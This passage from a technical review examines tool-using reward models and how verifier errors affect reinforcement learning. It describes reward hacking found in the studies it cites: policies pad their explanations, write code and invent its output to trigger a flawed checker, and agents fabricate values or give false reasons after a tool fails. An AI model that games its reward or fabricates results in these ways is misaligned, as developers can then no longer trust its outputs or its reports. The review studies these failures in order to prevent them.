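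Themis needed to discount Google Search results more because they were less reliable. A version that Li and colleagues trained only on search questions chose the better answer in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for a model without tools. The version trained on all seven tools lost this advantage, which Li and colleagues attribute to the mixed data. Training with more reliable tools may also have led Themis to rely too heavily on search results, but they did not test this.

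Themis also learned to predict what its tools would return. Its full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{RM} + \alpha \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \mathcal{L}_{tool(t)} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{Observation(t)} \big) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}_{Rationale} \right)$$

The first term is the ranking loss. The others measure how well the model reproduces the tool calls, the observations and the rationales in its training examples. Setting $\beta$ to 0, which removes the observations from the loss, lowered accuracy from 76% to 64% in the version trained only on search questions, and from 93.3% to 90.9% overall in the version trained on all tools. A model that can predict a tool's usual output might notice an unusual one, which would be a cue that the output may be wrong. But predicting observations may simply have helped Themis to read them, and the paper does not separate these explanations.

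Themis could also learn caution from the rationales it was trained to imitate. GPT-4 wrote them after receiving the observations, so they could note when a search returned nothing useful. This may explain why Themis wrote that the dictionary entry for "none" offered nothing specific. Such examples teach a judge to set aside useless results, but not to reject a believable result that is wrong, because GPT-4 would have had to detect the error first.

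### OpenReward: answers and search results from similar sources

Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward on more than 27,000 pairs of answers without human labels. They sampled a document, such as a Wikipedia passage or a scientific paper, and had a language model write a question about it. The model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once from memory. The answer written with the document counted as the better one.

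OpenReward has three search tools, which cover a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers, and the medical database PubMed. The sampled documents come from the same kinds of sources. Hu and colleagues do not say whether the tools' collections include the sampled documents themselves. If they do, a successful search returns the text that the better answer was based on.

The labels and the tool would then have the same errors. A copy of Wikipedia from 2018 names Ulisses Correia e Silva as the prime minister of Cabo Verde. If a training question came from that page, the label would favour the answer naming him, and the search would confirm it. A judge that discounted the page as out of date would lose its reward. Even without such overlap, the retrieved text supports the correct verdict in most of the judge's training cases.

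The reward formula itself does not discourage caution. It is

$$R = R_{EM} + \text{sign}(R_{EM}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{tool}$$

where $R_{EM}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $R_{tool}$ is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A correct verdict earns 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. The credit depends on which tool the judge chose and not on what the tool returned. A judge that searches the right database, receives a misleading page and ignores it can therefore still earn 1.5.

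Hu and colleagues tested three changes to this formula. Doubling $\lambda$ to 1 did not significantly change accuracy. When they removed the credit for tools, the judge largely stopped searching and became less accurate. When they gave the credit even for wrong verdicts, it searched too much. These tests don't show how much the judge relies on what it finds.

The way Hu and colleagues built the pairs may also let a judge ignore a bad search result for the wrong reason. In one of the paper's examples, the worse answer begins by admitting that the information provided does not cover the topic, so a judge could reject it without searching. RM-R1, a judge without tools, improved from 54% to 68% on the paper's three new test sets after training on the same pairs, so the text alone contains some hints about which answer is better. OpenReward reached 91%, which suggests that search matters much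 more. But if a single policy wrote both answers under the same conditions, there would be few such hints for a judge to use after a failed search.

OpenReward's prompt describes retrieval as often imperfect and instructs the judge to try a different query if it finds nothing useful. After two failed attempts, the judge should stop searching and reason without the tool. These instructions cover empty or irrelevant results, which the judge can recognise, but not a convincing page that is wrong.

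### TIR-Judge: a penalty for crashed code

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on about 26,000 sets of labelled answers. People labelled some of the preferences. The researchers compared answers in mathematics and general reasoning with known solutions, and used ready-made programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as a minimum word count. The judge writes its own code, so the labels do not come from its tool. The checking programs can make mistakes, but the judge's code will not necessarily repeat them.

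A run gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct, the output has the required format, and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. It gets 0.1 if the verdict is correct but the code fails or the format is wrong, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge makes eight runs on the same prompt, with the results below.

| Run | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, code ran (four runs) | 1 | +1.00 |
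| Correct verdict despite a crash (two runs) | 0.1 | −0.89 |
| Wrong verdict (two runs) | 0 | −1.10 |

Training penalizes a judge that recovered from a crash almost as much as one that was wrong. Most crashes probably come from the judge's own code, and penalizing those is reasonable because it teaches the judge to write working code. But if the sandbox ran out of memory or timed out, training penalizes a judge that handled the failure correctly. If the sandbox instead fails in all eight runs, with four correct verdicts at 0.1 and four wrong ones at 0, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training fully rewards recovery.

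Xu and colleagues also removed crashes from the examples that the judge imitates, keeping only runs with a correct verdict and no code errors. One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, first learns from about 10,000 runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns from its own earlier runs. For TIR-Judge-Zero, they kept one run per prompt and preferred the one with the fewest tool calls. This preference makes the judge efficient, but it also favours accepting the first result over rerunning a suspicious test.

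TIR-Judge has better conditions for learning about silent failures, in which a test runs without errors but checks the wrong thing. For instance, a test might count only capital letters when the instruction covers lowercase letters too. The judge receives a reward of 0 if it relies on the faulty result and gives the wrong verdict, and 1 if it detects the bug and gives the correct verdict. Such bugs occur naturally during training, the labels are independent of the judge's code, and the judge can find the bugs by rereading that code.

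The results do not show whether TIR-Judge learned to discount unreliable tools. On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow instructions, the untrained Qwen3-8B chose the better of two answers in 61.3% of cases without tools and 52.5% with code execution. After training, TIR-Judge-Zero reached 68.9%. Training made a harmful tool useful, but the judge may have learned to write better tests, run them at better moments or read their results more critically. The paper's error breakdown covers only failures that software can detect. Syntax errors fell from 4.95% to 1.20%, and runtime errors were zero even before training.

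### A fact-checker trained on the live web

A limited search of the literature from 2026 found no reward model that researchers had trained or tested with deliberately faulty tools. The studies it returned were about agents. The closest case is OpenFC, a fact-checker that Wang and colleagues trained to search. It gives verdicts on claims, as a judge does, but the researchers did not use it to reward a policy.

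OpenFC's training comes closer to meeting the three conditions than the training of Themis or OpenReward. The model searches the live web, where errors occur naturally. The labels come from existing datasets, including one of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The search tool blocks fact-checking sites, so it cannot simply return the label. The model can also see web addresses and several pages on the same subject, which may reveal that a page is unreliable.

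Before reinforcement learning, OpenFC is trained to imitate runs by a larger search model that GPT-5.1 supervised. From the second step on, GPT-5.1 checked, without access to the correct verdict, whether each proposed step followed from the latest evidence. It could also send back a verdict that lacked support. Wang and colleagues then kept 4,361 runs that reached the correct verdict after more than three tool calls. Such runs can include a misleading first result that later searches corrected. Xu and colleagues' preference for the fewest calls would tend to remove such examples.

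If a timeout, a network failure or an unavailable page spoils a valid call, Wang and colleagues leave the text of that call out of the update, so the model is not penalised for a reasonable search that failed. The reward for the run stays the same, so the model still has to reach the correct verdict without the missing result. A run that does so keeps its full reward for the verdict, whereas a correct TIR-Judge run with a crash earns 0.1.

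Across six fact-checking benchmarks, OpenFC's average accuracy rose from 50.6% for the untrained model with the same tools to 57.7% after imitation and 70.4% after reinforcement learning. On claims about numbers and dates, the share of exactly repeated searches and page visits fell from 8.3% after imitation to 0.2% after reinforcement learning, and the share of nearly identical retrieved content fell from 11.2% to 3.3%. OpenFC therefore has fewer chances to count the same page twice, but these results don't show that it can detect copies.

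Better discounting could explain these gains, but so could better queries. The main experiments measure accuracy on ordinary searches. To find out whether OpenFC learned to discount bad results, researchers would have to plant errors in its search results and compare its verdicts before and after training.

### What agents learn from bad outputs

Some developers have deliberately given agents poor tool outputs during training. Agents and judges learn in similar ways here, because both can earn rewards for matching a known answer. But the type of bad output matters, and most of these runs used outputs that are easier to recognise as bad than an outdated page.

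Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained search agents without a search engine. Another language model wrote five short documents in reply to each query, and the researchers could instruct it to write useful or "noisy" ones. They raised the share of noisy documents during training. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

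where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities at the start and the end, and $b$ is 4 by default. If the probability rises from 0 to 60%, it is only 20% halfway through, so the agent first learns to search and meets most of the bad documents later.

Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant 50% and tested the trained agents with Google. An agent based on Qwen2.5-3B averaged 34.5% correct across seven question sets with the rising schedule and 32.6% with the constant one. An agent based on Llama-3.2-3B averaged 36.1% and 34.8%. The constant schedule did better on some of the question sets. Both schedules include noisy documents, so the comparison does not show that including them is better than leaving them out.

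When Sun and colleagues prepared the simulator, they labelled a document "noisy" if it did not contain enough information to answer the query. The agent can learn from such documents to search again or to rely on its own knowledge. A reward model could learn the same from a simulated search engine, and might then stop treating missing evidence as a refutation. The simulator would have to write believable documents with wrong answers to teach the reward model to resist false evidence. This seems feasible, because the simulator already receives the question and its correct answer.

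In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) focused on failures such as timeouts and malformed outputs. They inserted failures into recorded agent runs, cut each run at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, such as a retry or a switch to another tool. This produced more than 50,000 training examples. When the trained agent meets an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a collection of more than 55 failures and follows the recovery listed there. The table shows the share of failures from which agents recovered.

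| Base model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without the lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

In the paper's abstract, Gemma improves from 23.75% to 89.86%, but the results table gives the final figure as 89.68%. Much of the gain comes from the lookup, not from what the model learned. For Llama, training on failures without the lookup was no better than training on successful runs.

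The agents trained only on successful runs are the most relevant to reward models, since Themis and TIR-Judge were also trained on data with failed runs removed. This training changed the recovery rate by less than 10 percentage points for three of the four base models, and it lowered the rate for Qwen. A reward model trained to imitate only clean runs may likewise learn little about how to recover from a crash.

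PALADIN's training also reduced false reports of success. The untrained Gemma agent falsely claimed success after 71% of failures, and the PALADIN version did so after 17%. A judge makes the equivalent mistake when it gives a verdict as if a crashed check had worked. All these rates depend heavily on GPT-5, which wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results against a list of expected recoveries. An agent could score well just by imitating how GPT-5 recovers. The rates also mainly cover visible failures, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a search that returns the wrong page without an error.

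*Careful Queries, Credible Results* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes WebFilter, which trains an agent to avoid bad pages before it reads them. The agent can restrict a search to a website or a range of dates, and its prompt recommends trusted sites such as Wikipedia. A run with a wrong answer normally earns 0, but earns 0.1 if at least one query used such a restriction or another advanced search command. For better answers, part of the reward depends on whether a larger language model judges that the commands helped.

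With the reward for using the commands, the share of queries that used them rose from less than 10% to more than 75%, but the agent did not always become more accurate. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require web search, accuracy was 65.8% with neither new reward and 65.2% with only the reward for using commands. When Dai and colleagues added the reward for using them well, accuracy rose to 74.3%, about 11 more correct answers.

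A reward model could use the same method. A search limited to pages from after 19 June 2026 would exclude the old profile of Cabo Verde's prime minister. But the judge would need a reason to check whether the prime minister had changed, or would have to search for recent pages routinely. Restricting the search to trusted sites would not be enough, because a trusted site can also be out of date. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that many errors remain after a successful search because the model misinterprets the results. WebFilter's rewards influence where the agent searches, but give it little direct training in deciding how far to trust a page it has already opened.

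Yang and colleagues tested training against plausible wrong outputs more directly. Their training methods did little to make agents reject wrong results while staying accurate with correct ones. Instructions to verify results worked better across web search, code execution and reports from other language models. For web search, labeling a source's reliability as low reduced the adoption of wrong results in every model tested.

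Explicit cues also help with visible failures. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave agents tool outputs guaranteed to be unusable. The agents responded dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, either by inventing a value or by giving a false reason for not answering. When the prompt required them to state first whether the retrieval had worked, the rate fell to 0.9%. Developers could add the same requirement to a reward model's prompt without any training, and reserve training for errors that show no visible sign of failure.

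## How much do wrong rewards harm training?

Some wrong rewards will reach the policy even if its reward model has learned to discount bad results. To measure how much they matter, researchers usually train a policy against a reliable rule-based checker and deliberately add errors to its verdicts, so they can compare the corrupted reward with the true one. A few of the experiments below use prompted judges instead, and none uses a trained reward model that calls tools.

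### Random errors shrink the signal

Let $a$ be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that earn a reward of 1, and let $b$ be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct answers that earn 0. An answer that is correct with probability $c$ earns 1 if it is correct and the verifier accepts it, or if it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Its average reward is

$$c(1-b) + (1-c)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,c$$

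With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the average reward is $0.1 + 0.7c$. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct earns 0.73 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.38. The better answer still earns more, but the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.35, 0.7 times its original size. The constant 0.1 makes no difference because training subtracts the group's mean reward.

Better answers still earn more on average as long as $a + b$ is below 1. At exactly 1, all answers earn the same on average, and above 1 the worse answers earn more. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes reward errors with the same two rates. As Gupta and Joshi describe its analysis, the policy learns at a speed proportional to $1-a-b$ while that number is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. On this view, random errors slow training but don't reduce final quality as long as $a + b$ stays below 1.

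Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this. If a share $c$ of the answers in a large group are correct, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers shrinks to

$$(1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = a + (1-a-b)\,c$$

of its original size. On a hard prompt, where only 5% of answers are correct, a false-acceptance rate of 10% leaves 0.56 of the signal, while a false-rejection rate of 10% leaves 0.95. There are 19 wrong answers for every correct one, so false acceptances make up about two thirds of the rewarded answers. On an easy prompt, where 95% of answers are correct, the two figures swap. Neither type of error is worse in general.

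### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo the shrinkage by replacing each reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. On average, a correct answer then gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

The correction only multiplies every difference between rewards by the same number, here 1.43, so a higher learning rate would have the same effect. If training also divides by the group's standard deviation, the number cancels and the advantages don't change. Cai and colleagues (2025) studied corrections of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that Cai and colleagues recovered the performance lost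 to random errors, and describe their correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

The developer also has to know the verifier's error rates, which can change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Its false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%, so a correction based on the first figure would no longer work for the stronger model.

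### Why tool errors break the assumption

Both formulas assume random errors. Search and parsing errors depend on what the answer says, so each answer $i$ has its own rates, and its average reward is

$$a_i + (1-a_i-b_i)\,c_i$$

Suppose a parser rejects the correct answer "180 minutes" 5% of the time and the equally correct "3 hours" 60% of the time. The two answers get average rewards of 0.95 and 0.40, so training teaches the policy to give times in minutes.

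An outdated page can reverse the ranking of correct and outdated answers to a question, even if errors are rare overall. In a set of 100 questions, for example, each might have one correct answer and one outdated answer that the policy could give. The search returns an outdated page for three of them, and the verifier is right about the other 97. Across all questions, $a$ and $b$ are about 0.03, so $1-a-b$ is about 0.94. But on the three affected questions, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts every outdated one. Both rates are 1 for these questions, so the factor is −1, and the policy receives a full-strength signal in the wrong direction. The correction formula would use the overall rates, so it would not fix this reversal.

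### Experiments with random flips

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped test results at random during training, then evaluated the models on 90 other problems without flipping any results. In their main experiment, they flipped either all the test results for all 16 answers to a prompt or none of them.

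Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 late in training without errors, and stayed within one percentage point of that score when errors flipped up to 20% of the groups. At 30%, it lost two points. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The best score in training fell from 0.900 to 0.817 at 40% and to 0.599 at 50%.

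Results were worse when flips affected single answers or single tests. The table shows the best score when each flip had a 10% chance. Some figures come from one or two runs.

| Errors in the training reward | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a prompt flipped together | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| All results for one answer flipped together | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result flipped separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

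The algebra explains why whole-group flips are so mild. Replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1-2p)\,A_i$$

When 20% of rewards are flipped at random, answer by answer, some correct answers in a group can be scored as wrong and some wrong ones as correct. Correct answers still score higher on average, but the average gap between them and wrong answers shrinks to 0.6 of its original size.

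An outdated page resembles a whole-group flip because it can affect every answer to the prompt. But the page gives the same wrong result every time, so $p$ is 1 for that prompt. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so correct updates usually followed a wrong one. They note that their random flips do not model persistent blind spots like this.

Flipping the rewards for a set share of questions comes closer to the errors that wrong search results cause. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. A model that learns to solve equations from the correctly rewarded questions can use the same skill on the others. Correctly rewarded questions help much less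 with facts, because questions about other countries won't teach the model who governs Cabo Verde.

Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B against two prompted judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in more than their error rates.

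### Do false rejections do more harm?

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the two error rates separately. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and flipped each answer's reward independently. They varied both rates from 0 to 50% and sampled 8, 16 or 32 answers per prompt, for a total of 108 runs per model.

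Generating more answers per prompt raised accuracy but did not close the gap between good and bad verifiers, contrary to the idea that random errors only slow training. But in a wider test with equal error rates, the larger model did better with 64 answers per prompt and 30% errors than with four answers and no errors. All the runs lasted one pass through the data, so much longer training might have closed the gap.

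Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false rejections do more damage than false acceptances. They base this on an equation fitted to their results. For the larger model, it predicts the highest accuracy with no false rejections and about 30% false acceptances. But their published equations only weakly support a general rule. The table shows the predicted change in final accuracy, in percentage points, when one rate is 30% and the other is zero.

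| Policy | 30% false acceptances | 30% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +8.5 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −6.1 | −2.1 |

For the larger model, the difference was under one point, and the equation implausibly predicts that either type of error alone improves training. For the smaller model, false acceptances did more harm. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once and advise caution about the predicted optimum. The clearest damage occurred when both error rates were high.

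Two other studies found that false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks after training without errors. It averaged 47.8% with 10% false rejections and 46.8% with 10% false acceptances, each over three runs. *Rate or Fate?* (Gupta and Joshi) reports a score of 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when false rejections dominated, and 14.6 when false acceptances did. In both cases with errors, $1-a-b$ was 0.3.

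Prompt difficulty could explain part of this disagreement. Qwen2.5 0.5B solves fewer of the problems than the 1.5B model, and the formula for the shrinking advantage implies that false acceptances do more harm when correct answers are rare. None of these experiments varied difficulty to test this.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one kind of systematic error at a time to the rule-based checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was correct 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%. The table shows how often each model was correct after training.

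| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
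| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false rejections did little harm because the model could avoid them by switching notation. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

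When a page is outdated, the policy can avoid a false rejection only by giving the outdated answer. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a checker rejects everything in some domain, the policy learns nothing useful there. A search engine that finds no pages on a subject could have this effect.

Systematic false acceptances caused either an early plateau in accuracy or a collapse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, which left the policy little to learn from. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy added it and mostly kept its correct reasoning. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

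The error rate at the start did not predict which of these would happen. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting only numbers on one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer errors at first, but accuracy ended lower, especially for OLMo. They then ran about 60 further trainings, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. For each phrase $t$, they calculated

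$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the phrase and $A_i^*$ is the advantage each would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than average. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" each appeared in about 12% of the initial answers. The first had a value of +0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. The second had a value of −0.13, and accuracy fell to 2%, because the policy took to repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem.

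How consistently an error occurs also matters. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the word at all. A search engine that returns an outdated page half the time may do far less damage than one that always returns it.

Sums can be checked perfectly. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten alongside the faulty one, which removed most of the damage from errors that cause a plateau. Countering the "python" collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

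### Measuring a verifier before training

If the error rate is a poor guide, developers need another way to tell whether a verifier is safe to train against. Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring how often the verifier prefers the worse of two answers. They used the task described earlier, in which a policy explains why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action.

Each action has ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data involved. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to work out every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. An explanation scores well if it cites all the features in one such set and no irrelevant ones. This exact score measured true quality throughout, while the policy learned from one of seven degraded verifiers:

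- The outcome-only verifier checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision, but does not penalise irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only verifier gives credit for each necessary feature and also ignores irrelevant ones.
- The noisy verifier randomly misreads which features the explanation cites.
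- The coarse verifier cannot distinguish between some similar features.
- The outdated-rule verifier works from a version of the rules with one rule missing.
- In the last verifier, a prompted judge (Claude Haiku) identifies the cited features, and a program then scores them.

The audit takes place before training and needs no policy. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations and controlled which features each one cited, including good explanations, incomplete ones and ones padded with every feature. They gave these to each verifier and calculated its selection error, the chance that it ranks the explanation with the lower true score above the other. A tie counts as half an error, so a verifier that cannot tell explanations apart has a selection error of 50%. They also recorded whether each verifier's scores were too high or too low on average.

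They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier. True quality on new rule sets started at 0.731. Training with the exact score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another (mean 0.871). The selection errors below are for the training rule sets, so those for random misreading differ from the earlier figures for a fixed rule set.

| Verifier | Selection error | True quality after training | Outcome |
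|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 45% | 0.714 | Starved |
| Sufficiency | 21% | 0.667 and 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall-only | 19% | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Noisy, 5% misread | 8% | 0.821 | Diluted |
| Noisy, 15% misread | 19% | 0.678 and 0.648 | Diluted |
| Noisy, 30% misread | 35% | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Coarse | 4% | 0.844 and 0.806 | Harmless |
| Outdated-rule | 7% | 0.875 and 0.840 | Harmless |
| Prompted judge | 9% | 0.865 | Harmless |

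The policy exploited the sufficiency verifier by padding its explanations. One late example cited eight features when only three mattered. In the first run, the measured reward on new rule sets reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Checking the explanations' length would not have revealed the problem, because the padded ones had an ordinary number of words.

The outcome-only verifier gave the policy little to learn from. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks, so all the advantages in a group were zero on 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading weakened the training signal, and the policy ended up better than its measured reward suggested. The coarse verifier, the outdated-rule verifier and the prompted judge often gave wrong scores but mostly ranked the explanations correctly. In one of the two runs with the coarse verifier, quality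 fell by slightly more than the limit Arunkumar and colleagues had set for "harmless".

The loss of true quality roughly followed

$$\text{loss} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which the rewards within a group differ, which a short trial run can estimate. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only verifier it gives only about half the actual loss. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the constants to these same runs, so the close match is a description and not a successful prediction.

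### An outdated rule and an outdated page

In these studies, the outdated-rule verifier is the closest equivalent to a judge that reads an old page. Deleting one rule changed the decision for 2% to 10% of possible actions, depending on the rule. The measured reward was far too low, at 0.62 and 0.46 in late training, but true quality rose about as much as it did with the exact score.

The task's design probably explains much of this. The prompt includes the decision, so nearly every explanation in a group states it. When the verifier wrongly checks for the opposite decision, it penalises them all equally, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes the penalty. The explanations still differ in the features they cite, and one missing rule usually leaves most of the comparison of those features intact.

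The answers to the Cabo Verde question differ on the fact that has changed, so the outdated page produces a selection error of 100% on that prompt. If such prompts are rare, the average selection error across a training set could still be below 7%, and average quality might hardly suffer, even while the policy learns the wrong answer to every question about a recent change. To detect this, a developer would have to measure selection error separately for recently changed facts.

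### What other runs confirmed

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software, a second model and several other changes. The sufficiency verifier lowered true quality in all ten new comparisons, clearly in seven, and padding increased in all ten. The outdated-rule verifier again did no harm. For a given selection error, verifiers that score too high again did more damage than those that score too low, by an estimated factor of 3.2, but this estimate is imprecise (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

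The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from the sufficiency verifier averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trained weights, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. They therefore withdrew the claim that a given selection error causes a given amount of damage.

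A test on 14 real sets of access rules was inconclusive. The task was so easy that training with the exact score skipped 85 of 150 updates, and no verifier caused a loss distinguishable from zero. An unstable training method can make an otherwise tolerable error cause a collapse, and can collapse even when the rewards are correct. In an early version without a limit on the size of each update, true quality fell to 0.083 with 15% misreading, and to 0.401 in one run with the exact score.

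### How far the findings fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies examine different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues found little harm from reward flips that, on average, preserve the ranking of answers within a group. Egashira and colleagues found severe harm from errors that reward a recognisable kind of wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion and add that training reinforces such an answer only if the policy can produce it often enough.

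Error rates do not predict the outcome of training. Selection error partly addresses this problem because it measures the rankings that training uses. But an audit can reveal a weakness only if its test answers trigger it. Arunkumar and colleagues detected the preference for padding because they included padded explanations. An audit of the arithmetic checker would have missed the "python" error if none of its test answers had contained that word.

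Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest another reason why the studies disagree. A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt can make that answer more likely on others, and rejecting it on others can make it less likely on the first. They tested this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. They accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts, so the false-acceptance rate was always the same. When that answer was different for every prompt, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% before training to 2.5% after. When it was the same for every prompt, the share after training was 16%, although it varied widely between runs.

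By this reasoning, a parser that accepts an empty answer to any question is more dangerous than an outdated profile of one prime minister, because training on other prompts does not discourage the empty answer. In the same toy task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. Li, Pandey and Chen present this reasoning as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a full-sized language model.

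In some studies, natural errors have had smaller effects than errors researchers planted. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing the false rejections Xu, Li and colleagues found in their mathematics checker raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also report that in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak tests raised the measured training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found more harm from wrong reference answers. Like an outdated page, these repeat the same error each time a prompt comes up. When half the references were wrong, five variants of the training algorithm did no better than the standard one. When all the references were wrong, Gupta and Joshi report, the score on a mathematics test fell by 9 points.

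None of these studies used a live search tool, whose errors would probably last longer than a random flip but not as long as a wrong reference answer. If the search engine replaces the old profile of Correia e Silva halfway through a training run, the same answer about Cabo Verde earns a reward of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The policy may then have trouble switching to the correct answer, because training can reinforce that answer only if the policy still writes it occasionally.

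## How can a policy profit from a tool's repeated mistakes?

A policy generates many answers during training, and some of them happen to trigger the tool's mistake. If those answers receive more reward on average than correct ones, training makes them more frequent. This can happen even if the policy has no knowledge of the mistake or of how the judge works, and no intent to deceive it.

### How a rare error spreads

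Suppose a judge that uses search accepts only 80% of correct answers, because it sometimes finds no page that confirms them. One kind of wrong answer repeats a claim found on many websites, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. At the start of training, the policy gives this wrong answer in 1% of cases and a correct answer in the other 99%.

In the simplest model of training, each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its average reward. Natural-gradient updates, which adjust for how the network's weights translate into probabilities, have this effect. If $\pi_w$ is the probability of the wrong kind and $\pi_c$ that of a correct answer, then

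$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_c} = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$$

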